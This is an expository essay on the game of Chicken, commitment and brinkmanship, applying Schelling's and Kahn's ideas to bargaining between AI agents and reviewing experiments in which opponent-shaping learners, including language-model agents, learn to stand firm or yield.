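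Schelling also gave a driving example in which one driver speeds up so that he can't stop, and the other, realising this, has to yield. The more famous image of a driver throwing his steering wheel out of the window comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965). Kahn's skilful player gets into the car visibly drunk and wearing dark glasses, then throws out the wheel once the car is at speed. He wins if his opponent sees this, but they may crash if the opponent is looking elsewhere or has done the same thing.

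Kahn's driver uses two tactics. Throwing away the wheel removes his ability to swerve, so his opponent knows that driving on will cause a crash. Being drunk leaves him able to swerve but makes it doubtful that he will, so an opponent who drives on risks a crash. Kahn called gaining an advantage from irrational conduct, or from the expectation of it, the "rationality of irrationality", in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter 2010). An article in the New Statesman also mentions both tactics, and objects that the logic of the game encouraged behaviour that made the game more dangerous.

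### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to crash on purpose is hard to believe, because anyone who carried it out would suffer too. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) has a chapter on a different kind of threat, one "That Leaves Something to Chance". The threatening side starts something that may end in disaster whatever it chooses later, such as a naval confrontation in which a nervous captain might open fire. It therefore doesn't have to claim that it would choose disaster.

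Schelling pictured the brink as a steepening slope on which a climber may slip at any point. If two climbers are roped together, one can frighten the other by moving further down. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) calls the brink his central metaphor for such threats, though the word "brinkmanship" was already in use. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he described nuclear crises as a competition in risk-taking. Kahn had used the same phrase the year before, and a review in The New York Review of Books quoted his warning that people who compete in taking risks may be unlucky.

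A player who has made a binding commitment can no longer yield, so only the other player can prevent a crash. In brinkmanship, both players can yield at any time, but the crash may come while each is still waiting for the other. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, therefore model the Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic game of Chicken in which both sides can use brinkmanship.

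### Why the table cannot hold either move

The agents in the one-shot table choose at the same time, so neither can bind itself first. There is also no gradual risk, because the crash is certain if both stand firm and impossible otherwise.

A table can represent any sequence of moves, but it differs from the table for simultaneous moves. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts how John von Neumann defined games as sequences and then reduced them to a single stage in which players choose complete strategies simultaneously. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 sees the move, agent 2 needs a plan that covers each of agent 1's two possible moves, so it has four plans to choose from instead of two.

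| | Always yield | Always stand firm | Do the opposite of agent 1 | Copy agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stands firm | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 yields | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

Once agent 1 has moved, agent 2's best response is always to do the opposite, so agent 1 should stand firm and take 6. The table has another equilibrium, in which agent 2 plans to stand firm regardless and agent 1 yields. That equilibrium depends on agent 2 threatening to crash into agent 1 even after agent 1 has bound itself, which agent 2 wouldn't want to do. Schelling's main concern was whether a threat is believable, and that can't be determined from a table of simultaneous plans without also checking what each player would do at each point.

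### The highest risk worth running

Suppose agent 1 is certain that agent 2 will yield if agent 1 holds out a little longer, but holding out carries a probability r of a crash. Yielding now brings S. Holding out brings T with probability 1 − r and P with probability r. It is the better choice when

(1 − r)T + rP > S, that is, when r < (T − S)/(T − P).

In the running example the limit is (6 − 4)/(6 − 0), or one third. With the payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10 in Clifton's version of Chicken, it is 2/11, or about 18%. Daniel Ellsberg used a threshold of this kind in lectures on blackmail in 1959, and later writers call it the *critical risk*. A worse crash makes players more cautious, but some risk is worth running for the larger share unless the crash is infinitely bad.

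One third is the highest possible figure, because it assumes that the other side will certainly give way. If agent 1 thinks there is only an even chance that the other side will give way, and would otherwise have to yield itself, holding out is worth 5 on average if there is no crash, and the highest risk worth running falls to one fifth.

The critical risk is also the size of threat needed to move an opponent. If agent 1 can expose both sides to a risk of just over one third unless agent 2 yields, agent 2 should yield, and a threat of certain disaster would work no better. In his 1956 essay, Schelling wrote that a threat is never too large if people believe it, because a successful threat is never carried out, but this holds only if success is guaranteed. Suppose there is a 25% chance that agent 2 is already bound and can't yield. Agent 1 then gets an average of 4.5 by threatening certain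 disaster. It gets almost 5.2 by threatening a risk of one third and giving way if both survive, because a failed threat then leads to disaster only a third of the time.

If the agents can make any demand, the greedier one has the lower critical risk under the same formula, which puts it under more pressure to concede. Suppose agent 1 demands 7 and agent 2 demands 5. Agent 1 would lose 2 out of 7 by yielding, so its critical risk is 29%. Agent 2 would lose 2 out of 5, so its critical risk is 40%. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the side with the lower critical risk should make the next concession. Here agent 1 concedes a little, and the agents continue in this way until they reach 5:5. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Zeuthen's procedure leads to the same division as Nash's rule. In the Chicken table, both agents demand 6 and have the same critical risk, so nothing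 pushes them towards 5:5.

### When the risk rises step by step

Robert Powell modeled brinkmanship formally in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) and *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988). Two states take turns, and each can either back down or escalate. Escalating raises the risk that events get out of control, so all-out war can start without either state choosing it.

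In a simplified version of such a contest, using the running example, agent 1 can open by demanding 6 without risk. Agent 2 can resist at a 10% risk of a crash. Agent 1 can hold out at a further risk of 20%, then agent 2 at 30%, then agent 1 at 40%, and so on. Whoever gives up gets 4, and the other gets 6.

We can solve this by working backward. Agent 1 would never run a 40% risk, which is above its limit of one third. Agent 2 knows this and would accept the 30% step, since a 70% chance of 6 is worth 4.2. Agent 1 would therefore give up at the 20% step, so agent 2 can safely resist at 10%. Agent 1 foresees that it will lose and offers agent 2 the larger share immediately, so neither runs any risk. But if the steps were 15%, 30% and 45%, agent 1 would have the last turn at a bearable risk, and it would get 6. When two equally resolute agents know everything about each other, the division can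 depend on which one happens to have that turn.

The outcome changes if one agent can better bear a breakdown. Suppose company 1 again has another partner who would pay it 3. Its agent's critical risk doubles to two thirds, while agent 2's remains one third. Agent 1 can now outlast agent 2 with either set of steps, so agent 2 concedes at once and agent 1 gets 6. In a model with rising risk, a good alternative therefore strengthens an agent's bargaining position, as it ordinarily does, whereas in the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot table it weakens that position.

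The simpler model doesn't explain why crises happen, because the weaker side always gives in before anyone runs a risk. In Powell's fuller models, each state is unsure how much risk the other will bear, so both may escalate, and the more resolute one doesn't always win. The ultimatum game isolates the effect of this private information in a simpler setting. Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crisis between language models includes the same uncertainty.

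Even small risks add up over repeated crises. If each crisis carries a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in seven crises is 52%. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Kahn likewise warned that the probability of war from playing Chicken "once too often" might be very high.

### When an attempt to commit may fail

Schelling's buyer knows that his bet will hold. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford dropped that assumption. His bargainers try to commit themselves without knowing whether backing down will later be easy. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen simplified the idea in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) by giving every attempt a fixed chance of success.

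To add their device to the running example, suppose that before negotiating, the agents decide independently whether to try to bind themselves to 6. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. An unbound agent yields to a bound one, two unbound agents take 5 each, and two bound agents crash.

- If neither agent tries, each gets 5.
- If only one tries, it gets 6 with probability q and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 + q. The other gets 5 − q.
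- If both try, each gets 6 with probability q(1 − q), 4 with the same probability, 5 with probability (1 − q)², and nothing with probability q². This averages 5 − 5q².

The table gives one agent's average payoff. An agent that expects the other to hold back should try, since 5 + q is more than 5. If it expects the other to try, trying yields 5 − 5q² and holding back yields 5 − q, so trying is better when 5q² is less than q, or when q is below 0.2. Trying is therefore the better choice below 0.2 whatever the other agent does.

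| Chance of success (q) | Only this agent tries | Neither tries | Only the other tries | Both try | Crash rate if both try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.95 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

When commitments are unreliable, the payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents try to commit, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When q is above 0.2, the payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, and trying to commit takes the place of standing firm. Each agent wants to be the only one to try, and the worst outcome for both is that both try. At q = 1, the payoffs are the same as in the original Chicken table. So the ability to commit doesn't get the agents out of Chicken, because they now play it over whether to try to commit.

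The choice of whether to try also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent tries with probability 1/(5q). Each agent therefore ends up bound one fifth of the time, and both are bound in 4% of cases, as in the one-shot game. More reliable commitments don't change this rate, because the agents attempt them less often. But this holds only if each agent correctly predicts how often the other will try. If both companies build agents that always try, increasing q from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the crash rate from 4% to 25%.

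The critical value of 0.2 comes from the limited menu. The general formula is (T − R)/((T − R) + (S − P)), so the value depends on how much an agent that yields would lose in a crash. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, players can commit to any share, including the whole gain. An unbound agent that faces a demand for all 10 gets nothing, the same as in a crash, so S equals P and the critical value rises to 1. Accordingly, Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when committing lowers a player's payoff only slightly and succeeds with any probability q below 1, both sides try it. Conflict then occurs with probability q², which is 81% at q = 0.9. The Chicken table guarantees 4 to an agent that yields, which gives agents a reason for caution that may not exist when they can demand the whole gain.

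A bound agent may still be able to back down if it accepts a penalty. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models commitment as a penalty for making concessions, and how firmly a player can commit depends on what it demands. The players either agree at once on compatible demands or make incompatible ones, in which case one of them concedes after a delay and takes the penalty. Competing commitments can therefore delay agreement without destroying the whole gain.

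### Programs that read each other

People's commitments tend to be crude, such as "6 or nothing". A computer program can encode a commitment with many conditions, and the other side may be able to inspect it. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, the programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one.

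For Chicken, the corresponding program yields to an exact copy of itself and stands firm against anything else. Two copies get 5 each, while a player who submits something else faces a firm opponent and gets at most 4. This conditional commitment enforces the even split, making it an equilibrium between programs even though it isn't one between ordinary players of Chicken.

These programs don't solve the problem of choosing a division. Another pair of identical programs could give company 1 the larger share and stand firm against all other programs, and that pair would be just as stable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In Chicken that minimum is 4, which allows every average division from 6:4 to 4:6. In the demand game it is 0, which allows every division. If company 1 submits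 the 6:4 program and company 2 submits the 5:5 program, both programs stand firm because they differ, and the result is a crash.

They would also crash if both intended 5:5 but wrote their code differently. Later researchers designed programs that try to prove how the other program will behave instead of comparing its text. This prevents crashes between programs written to seek the same division, but not between programs written to seek different ones.

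### Racing to commit

If the first to commit wins, each side has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo described where this might lead for AI in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). An agent may bind itself before it has thought carefully, because thinking longer could mean discovering that the other side has already committed. A sophisticated agent might even be able to predict the other's commitment without receiving any message. It would then have a reason to avoid making the prediction, since knowing about the commitment would lead it to yield.

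We can use Schelling's letters to estimate the danger. Suppose each agent becomes able to bind itself at a random moment within ten days, and a message takes one day to arrive. If each agent binds itself as soon as it can, unless it has already heard from the other, they will bind themselves within a day of each other and crash 19% of the time.

Agent 1 can do better by using the critical risk. If it holds back, agent 2 will bind itself and leave agent 1 with 4. If agent 1 goes ahead and there is no crash, it gets 6. It should therefore go ahead only if the chance of a crash is below one third. On day 3, having heard nothing, it puts that chance at 25%. On day 5 the chance reaches one third, and from then on agent 1 should wait. With faster messages, it would still go ahead at a later date, because there would be less time in which both agents could act without knowing that the other had.

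This suggests that fast and reliable communication between AI systems would make accidental clashes rarer, although the first agent to commit would still take the larger share. But the calculation assumes that agents don't control when they can commit. If companies can build in commitments during training, they may race to do so at that earlier stage, when they may have no messages from each other to read.

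### Making a clash less costly

Some proposals leave the demands unchanged and try to reduce the damage when they conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider people who delegate a game to representatives and can't predict how those representatives will play. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have played.

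In the running example, the companies could agree on a small fallback project that pays each of them 2 instead of 0 if both agents stand firm. They would instruct the agents to bargain exactly as they would if the fallback were worth nothing. All the other outcomes would stay the same. The companies don't need to agree on who deserves the 6, which avoids most of the regress of rules that Torges described. They do need to agree on the fallback, and choosing between fallbacks of 3:1 and 1:3 would itself be a small distributional conflict.

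A fallback that makes a clash less harmful can leave both agents worse off if they don't follow the instruction to bargain as before. At the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each agent stands firm 20% of the time and gets 4.8 on average. If the agents keep that behaviour, the fallback raises the average to 4.88. But if they take account of the milder clash, at the new mixed equilibrium each stands firm a third of the time. They then clash in 11% of plays instead of 4%, and the average falls to 4.67.

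One proposed safeguard is a *surrogate goal*, which makes an agent as averse to a harmless substitute as to the real harm. Another is to build renegotiation into programs that can read each other. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate after a clash. Renegotiation can then guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that it could get in any efficient outcome. If the only efficient splits are 6:4, 5:5 and 4:6, that payoff is 4, so the pair loses at most 2 in a clash instead of 10. If any split of the 10 is possible, the lowest payoff is 0 and the guarantee adds nothing. A model that allows only a few splits therefore again makes the conflict look easier to contain.

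### A model of AI bargaining without equilibrium

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) combines several of these ideas in a qualitative model. Two AI agents contest a resource, such as an allocation of computing power or a legal settlement, and each eventually chooses a program to bargain on its behalf. T is the first moment at which each agent knows which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs either settle on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and take their outside options.

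Agents make most of the interesting choices before T. An agent can commit to part of its program, for example by promising never to accept less than half. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. Closing a channel is Schelling's tactic of being unavailable for messages. It may discourage the other agent from making a greedy commitment, which would be pointless if it couldn't influence anyone. But Schelling observed that being unavailable doesn't help once the sender is bound to a threat and the messenger is on his way. DiGiovanni also calls the tactic risky, because both agents might try it.

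His example program demands 100% if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50%. In the running example, two copies of it would get 5 each. It takes all 10 from a program that always gives in, and fights one that insists on 6. It is less rigid than a simple commitment, but it can still clash with other programs, and it punishes those that are too accommodating.

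In a comment on the July version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader questions whether a clash has to be so destructive. Each side could instead commit to destroying part of what the other takes, in proportion to its own shortfall. Two sides that both insist on 51% would then end up with 47% each. Under the same rule, two agents that both insist on 6 out of 10 would get 2 each, which is the fallback value in the earlier calculation. The same difficulty therefore arises, because agents that expect a milder penalty may insist on 6 more often.

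DiGiovanni simplifies by assuming that the agents make only fully credible commitments and that neither has private information. He expects both assumptions to fail in practice but doubts that this would change which remedies look most promising, and he gives safe Pareto improvements as an example. His argument is reasonable for private information about the least each side would accept, because a fallback reduces the damage from a clash whether private information or stubbornness caused it.

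It is less convincing for information about the agents' commitments to the remedy itself. A company may falsely claim that its agent treats the fallback as being as bad as a real crash. With a fallback of 2, the mixed equilibrium improves on the original 4.8 only if the agents bargain as though a clash were worth less than about 1.1, so an outsider who can't verify how the agents value the fallback can't tell whether the remedy will help. DiGiovanni lists tools for looking inside AI systems among the ways agents might make commitments verifiable, but his model assumes that such verification works.

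Assuming that commitments are credible also obscures how the game changes at q = 0.2. When commitments are unreliable, both sides would benefit from a ban on attempting them, but each would want to break it, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When they are reliable, an agent that expects the other to attempt one would rather hold back. Reputation is also missing, because only two agents interact at a time. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. An AI system that negotiates with thousands of customers could easily make such a pledge, since other customers might learn of each concession.

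DiGiovanni also departs from standard theory by not assuming equilibrium. Before T, his agents may have badly mistaken beliefs about each other's commitments. He considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining, but has left the full argument for a later post. The results on programs already provide part of that argument, because they allow almost any division as an equilibrium and give two strangers no reason to expect the same division.

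In the commitment stage, dropping the assumption changes nothing when q is below 0.2, because trying is best whatever an agent expects. Above 0.2, the 4% crash rate no longer follows. At q = 0.5, an agent should try if it thinks the chance that the other will try is below 40%. If each puts that chance at 30%, both try, and they crash in a quarter of cases. Ellingsen and Miettinen's result largely holds without the assumption, because it rests on ruling out inferior choices in successive rounds.

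Dropping the assumption of equilibrium makes most sense for a single encounter between systems that know little about each other. It makes less sense for agents that meet repeatedly or learned from similar data, since experience can correct their mistaken forecasts of each other. But experience can also teach one agent that the other never gives way, and some learning agents come to behave as if they were committed even though nothing binds them.

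## Learning agents in Chicken: does anything like brinkmanship appear?

When two learning agents play Chicken many times, one of them usually ends up standing firm while the other yields. This pattern alone doesn't show that one agent threatened the other, because a convention about who yields would produce it too. Under a convention, each agent does what is best for itself given what the other does, and neither has to pressure the other.

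Brinkmanship should leave three further signs. First, an agent that uses it stands firm even when this lowers its immediate payoff, because standing firm changes what the other agent does later. Second, the agent that adjusts less readily gets the larger share. Third, two agents that both use the tactic crash more often than two that don't, because each waits for the other to give way.

### How an opponent-aware learner takes a step

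Let a be the probability that agent 1 stands firm and b the probability that agent 2 does. In the running example, agent 1's average payoff is V₁ = 5 + a − b − 5ab, and agent 2's is V₂ = 5 + b − a − 5ab. A naive learner calculates how its payoff would change if it became slightly firmer while the other agent stayed the same. For agent 1, this rate of change is 1 − 5b, so it becomes firmer if agent 2 stands firm less than 20% of the time and less firm if agent 2 does so more often.

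LOLA, the opponent-aware algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces b with the value that b should have after agent 2's next learning step. It assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner. The look-ahead, η, is the size of the step that LOLA expects agent 2 to take, and a larger η amounts to looking several steps ahead. When η is small, agent 1's slope becomes

∂V₁/∂a + η (∂V₂/∂b)(∂²V₁/∂a∂b) + η (∂V₁/∂b)(∂²V₂/∂a∂b).

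Here ∂V₁/∂a is the naive slope, the rate at which V₁ changes as a rises, and ∂²V₁/∂a∂b is the rate at which that slope changes as b rises. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, labels the two added terms "anticipate" and "shape". The middle term, "anticipate", accounts for how agent 2 is about to change its behaviour. If agent 2 is about to yield more often, standing firm is worth more. The last term, "shape", combines how much agent 2's behaviour matters to agent 1 with how much agent 1's firmness changes agent 2's next step.

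Suppose both agents always stand firm and so always crash. The naive slope is −4, which pushes agent 1 to back off. The anticipating term adds 20η, because agent 1 expects agent 2 to back off too. The shaping term adds 30η, because agent 1 expects agent 2 to back off faster if agent 1 stays firm. The sum is positive whenever η is above 0.08. With η at 0.1, each agent predicts that the other's probability of standing firm will fall from 100% to 60%, which would make standing firm worth 2.4 on average. Both therefore stay firm, so neither prediction comes true and both keep getting 0.

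Anticipation alone can cause this crash. Without the shaping term, the slope is −4 + 20η, which is positive once η is above 0.2. Each agent then predicts that the other's firmness will fall below 20%, and the best reply to such an opponent is to stand firm. Two agents can therefore crash because both forecast badly, even if neither is trying to influence the other. A high crash rate is weak evidence of brinkmanship unless we know which term caused it.

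Alistair Letcher and colleagues called this sort of overconfidence in LOLA "arrogant behavior" and proposed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) as a remedy. SOS leaves the anticipating term at full strength but multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step so that shaping can't reverse the direction given by the other two terms.

### Hutter's experiment

Hutter tested these algorithms on agents that could predict each other's moves, much like programs that read each other. Each agent learned four probabilities: how often to act on a prediction of its opponent's move, and how often to swerve when it predicted a swerve, when it predicted that the opponent would go straight, and when it made no prediction. To avoid an endless loop of predictions, each agent had to act without one at least 0.1% of the time.

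In Hutter's version of Chicken, an agent gets 40 for standing firm when the other yields, 30 if both yield, 0 for yielding when the other stands firm, and −30 if both stand firm. The pair earns 60 if both yield but only 40 if one does, so the game is a social dilemma as well as a dispute over shares, unlike the division of a fixed gain of 10. The agents started with all their probabilities near 50% and took 1,000 learning steps, and Hutter repeated each pairing 100 times.

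With two naive learners, one always ended up firm and the other yielded, for an average of 20 each. Small differences between their starting values decided which agent got the 40, so the roles are an arbitrary convention. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) shows that the mixed equilibrium in Chicken is a saddle point, so any small difference between the agents grows.

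The result depended less on chance when the agents used LOLA with different look-aheads. The table gives the average payoff of the agent named in each row.

| | Against look-ahead 1 | Against look-ahead 3 | Against look-ahead 10 | Against look-ahead 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| Look-ahead 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Look-ahead 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
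| Look-ahead 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An agent with look-ahead 3 earned 33.0 against one with look-ahead 1, which earned 9.8. The agents differed only in look-ahead, so that must have decided who usually yielded. In a similar match between two SOS learners, Hutter observed that the one with look-ahead 3 won because it stopped responding to its predictions and went straight unconditionally, leaving its opponent to yield or crash. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. However, the agent was not bound to keep going straight, and a later learning step could in principle have made it responsive again.

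Looking further ahead does not always help. An agent with look-ahead 10 earned nothing against one with look-ahead 1. Hutter attributes this to an agent with a long look-ahead assuming that the opponent will keep moving in its current direction for much longer than it will.

A simplified game, in which each agent learns only its probability of standing firm, suggests why this makes the agent yield. Each agent adjusts a number that an S-shaped curve converts into that probability. The curve is steep around 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. If both agents start at 50%, an agent with look-ahead 10 predicts that its opponent will always yield after one step. More pressure would then achieve nothing, so the shaping term vanishes and the agent raises its number by only 2.5. An agent with look-ahead 1 predicts that its opponent will still stand firm 8% of the time, so it can gain from more pressure.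 It raises its number by 10.5 and immediately becomes almost certain to stand firm, and the other agent then learns to yield. Hutter's agents are more complicated, and the best look-ahead for them was higher than in this simplified game.

Two agents with the same look-ahead did not crash much more often in these matches. A crash cuts the pair's total to −60, while every pair's total in the table was at least 39. For some intermediate look-aheads, two LOLA agents were most likely to both yield, which is the opposite of what brinkmanship on both sides should produce.

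The crashes came when Hutter switched to the original versions of LOLA and SOS, which approximate the payoff with the three-term formula. His main results instead use the exact payoff at the opponent's predicted position. With the approximation and a large look-ahead, both agents could end up going straight, for −30 each. In the simplified game, an agent with look-ahead 10 raises its underlying number by about 370 instead of 2.5, because the added terms grow in proportion to η even though the curve flattens out. Both agents then go straight practically every time, and the curve there is so flat that further crashes hardly change their behaviour.

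SOS didn't prevent this, since it limits only the shaping term. Hutter points out that if both agents are going straight, each may keep going because it expects the other to swerve. The exact and approximate versions had the same payoffs, so whether the agents crashed depended on the approximation.

In an appendix, Hutter let the agents play Chicken indefinitely and base each move on the previous round. Both agents yielded more often than in the single-round game, across a wide range of look-aheads. Repetition lets an agent answer firmness in one round with firmness in the next, which may make it less attractive to exploit a partner that yields.

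### Choosing a learner as a commitment by its owner

Hutter also considers the agents' owners, who each pick an algorithm and a look-ahead before learning starts and can't change them afterwards, so the other side's agent has to adapt to that choice. This resembles Schelling's bargaining agent with instructions that are hard to change. An owner who picks a learner that will become unresponsive has committed to a firm demand without specifying it.

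In Chicken, look-ahead 3 was the best choice against every opponent in the table, or close enough that the difference could be chance. If both owners choose it, each can expect about 21, hardly more than the 20 that two naive learners get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same choice raised payoffs from 10 each to almost 30 each, because each agent uses its influence over the other to make cooperation worthwhile. In Chicken, each agent uses that influence to get the larger share, so the two efforts cancel out.

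The owners' choices of algorithm can leave both of them worse off, not just cancel each other out. Hutter also tried the tandem game, in which each player gains by raising its own number but both lose if the sum of the two numbers is too high. Two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. The owners therefore faced a Prisoner's Dilemma when choosing between the algorithms, similar to the choice of whether to attempt an unreliable commitment.

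### Would better forecasts prevent the crashes?

Two LOLA agents misjudge each other because each treats the other as a naive learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) investigated whether correcting this mistake would remove the overconfidence. One approach is to add levels, so that the agent assumes its opponent uses LOLA, or assumes that its opponent assumes it uses LOLA, and so on. This process doesn't always converge. Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), trains neural networks to produce a pair of learning rules that correctly predict each other's next step.

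They tested Chicken with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −100. At high look-aheads, agents trained with approximate LOLA or SOS crashed, while those trained with exact LOLA, higher-order LOLA or COLA swerved. Competitive gradient descent, which anticipates the opponent without trying to shape it, also led agents to swerve. Chicken was the only game they tried in which exact and approximate LOLA learned different behavior, which supports Hutter's finding that the approximation matters.

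Differences in how accurately the agents predicted each other don't explain which ones crashed. Willi and colleagues measured the prediction error for each pair of learning rules. At a look-ahead of 0.5, the error was 0.03 for COLA and 4,320 for fourth-order LOLA, yet both learned to swerve. The payoffs may have encouraged swerving, since going straight is the better choice in this game only if the other agent goes straight less than 1% of the time.

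Correct forecasts don't guarantee restraint either. Willi and colleagues used the tandem game to prove that learning rules can push agents away from stable outcomes even when each rule correctly predicts the other. They concluded that opponent shaping remains arrogant even when it is consistent. An agent can know that its opponent is also trying to shape it and still find it advantageous to push.

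### Firm and yielding roles without any pressure

Agents can learn the two roles in Chicken without being given a choice between two moves. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained pairs of deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid along paths that intersected. Deep Q-networks use a neural network to estimate the value of each move. Each agent got a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every moment it took.

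Although the agents' positions were symmetric, the one that found the reward first learned to go straight across, while the other learned to step aside or wait. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected a solution in which both agents gave way a little and shared the loss, but the agents never settled on one.

This supports using Chicken as a model, because the firm and yielding roles emerged in an environment with many possible routes. R equals S in Reddi and Vinnicombe's payoff table, so their game is on the borderline of Chicken, like the demand game in which any leftover is wasted.

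This is poor evidence of brinkmanship, because both agents were naive learners and neither took account of its effect on the other. One agent got into the habit of going straight before the other had a good route, and the other then found the best reply. The first agent's head start had some of the same effect as a commitment to going straight.

Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, includes a version of Chicken in which agents walk around collecting "hawk" or "dove" tokens before they confront each other. Its scenarios pair trained agents with unfamiliar partners, some of which mostly play hawk. The partners don't learn during the test, so the scenarios can show whether an agent recognises a firm opponent and yields, but not whether the agent can teach an opponent to yield.

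### Agents that train on the opponent's whole course of learning

LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, and its designers have to build in a formula for how it influences the opponent's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) proposed a method that needs no such formula. It treats the opponent's course of learning as a longer game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. The agent learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most over 100 opponent updates, so early crashes can be worthwhile if they lead to higher payoffs later.

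A later method based on this one also worked in larger groups. *Leading the Pack* (2023) tested it in Snowdrift, a many-player game similar to Chicken in which drivers share the work of clearing a road. Each driver would rather leave the shovelling to others, but would shovel alone if nobody else did. The shapers heavily exploited naive co-players.

In experiments like these, a shaper faces a learner that does not shape back. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced agents that reason about their opponents at different levels. A later revision, which cites work from 2025, tests them against a shaper called LOQA in repeated Chicken. A player gets 1 for standing firm against a yielder, 0 if both yield, −2 for yielding to a firm opponent and −4 if both stand firm. LOQA assumes that its opponent estimates the value of each move and more often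 picks the move with the higher estimate, and it adjusts its own firmness to change those estimates.

LOQA stood firm against an agent that ignored its opponent's choices and one that predicted them from past frequencies, and both learned to yield. A more sophisticated "level-2" agent, which treats its opponent as adapting to it, had beaten an older algorithm, WoLF-PHC, by standing firm until WoLF-PHC yielded. It also stood firm against LOQA, but LOQA never yielded, and the two agents kept crashing, for a payoff of −4 each.

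This is the best evidence so far that learners can reproduce the clash in Schelling's account. The level-2 agent's firmness succeeded against an opponent that adapted and led to repeated crashes against one that was equally unyielding. But the level-2 agent also kept wrongly predicting that LOQA would concede.

Gallego and colleagues avoided the crash with an agent that kept several models of its opponent and updated its confidence in each. The agent recognised that LOQA would not yield, so it yielded and received −2. This was its best response, but it gave LOQA the largest possible payoff. Agents that are good at recognising firmness increase the payoff from being firm, which is the incentive behind Kokotajlo's commitment races.

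### A language model as the shaper

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) extended opponent shaping to language models. They trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play repeated Chicken with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and −5. Each round, an agent answered S for swerve or G for go straight. A naive learner updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five blocks of 20 rounds, so its training included the naive learner's reactions to its play.

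In ten runs with two naive learners, each pair settled into one firm and one yielding player, as Hutter's did. When one agent was a shaper, it averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving and forced its preferred outcome. It did nearly as well against opponents that initially swerved only a quarter of the time. Its advantage was less reliable, at 2.77 to 1.23, when the prompt listed the two moves in the opposite order.

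Garcia Segura and colleagues also checked whether the shaper won merely because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes, and that learner got the better deal in 80% of runs. When they changed the letters for the other learner's moves to N and M, the better-informed learner got the worse deal every time. The model's initial preference for certain letters had determined who yielded. The shaper still got a payoff of almost 3 against an opponent with these new letters.

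So something about the shaper's training changed who yielded, but the cause may have been its low learning rate rather than the shaping. The shaper learned at a tenth of the naive learner's rate, while both agents in the control experiment learned at the same rate. With these payoffs, an agent does better by swerving if its opponent goes straight more than one time in seven. In the control experiment, the better-informed learner started out going straight at least 40% of the time. If the shaper began in a similar way and changed slowly, a faster learner would learn to swerve first, and the shaper would then do better by going straight. A naive learner with the same low learning rate might also have won.

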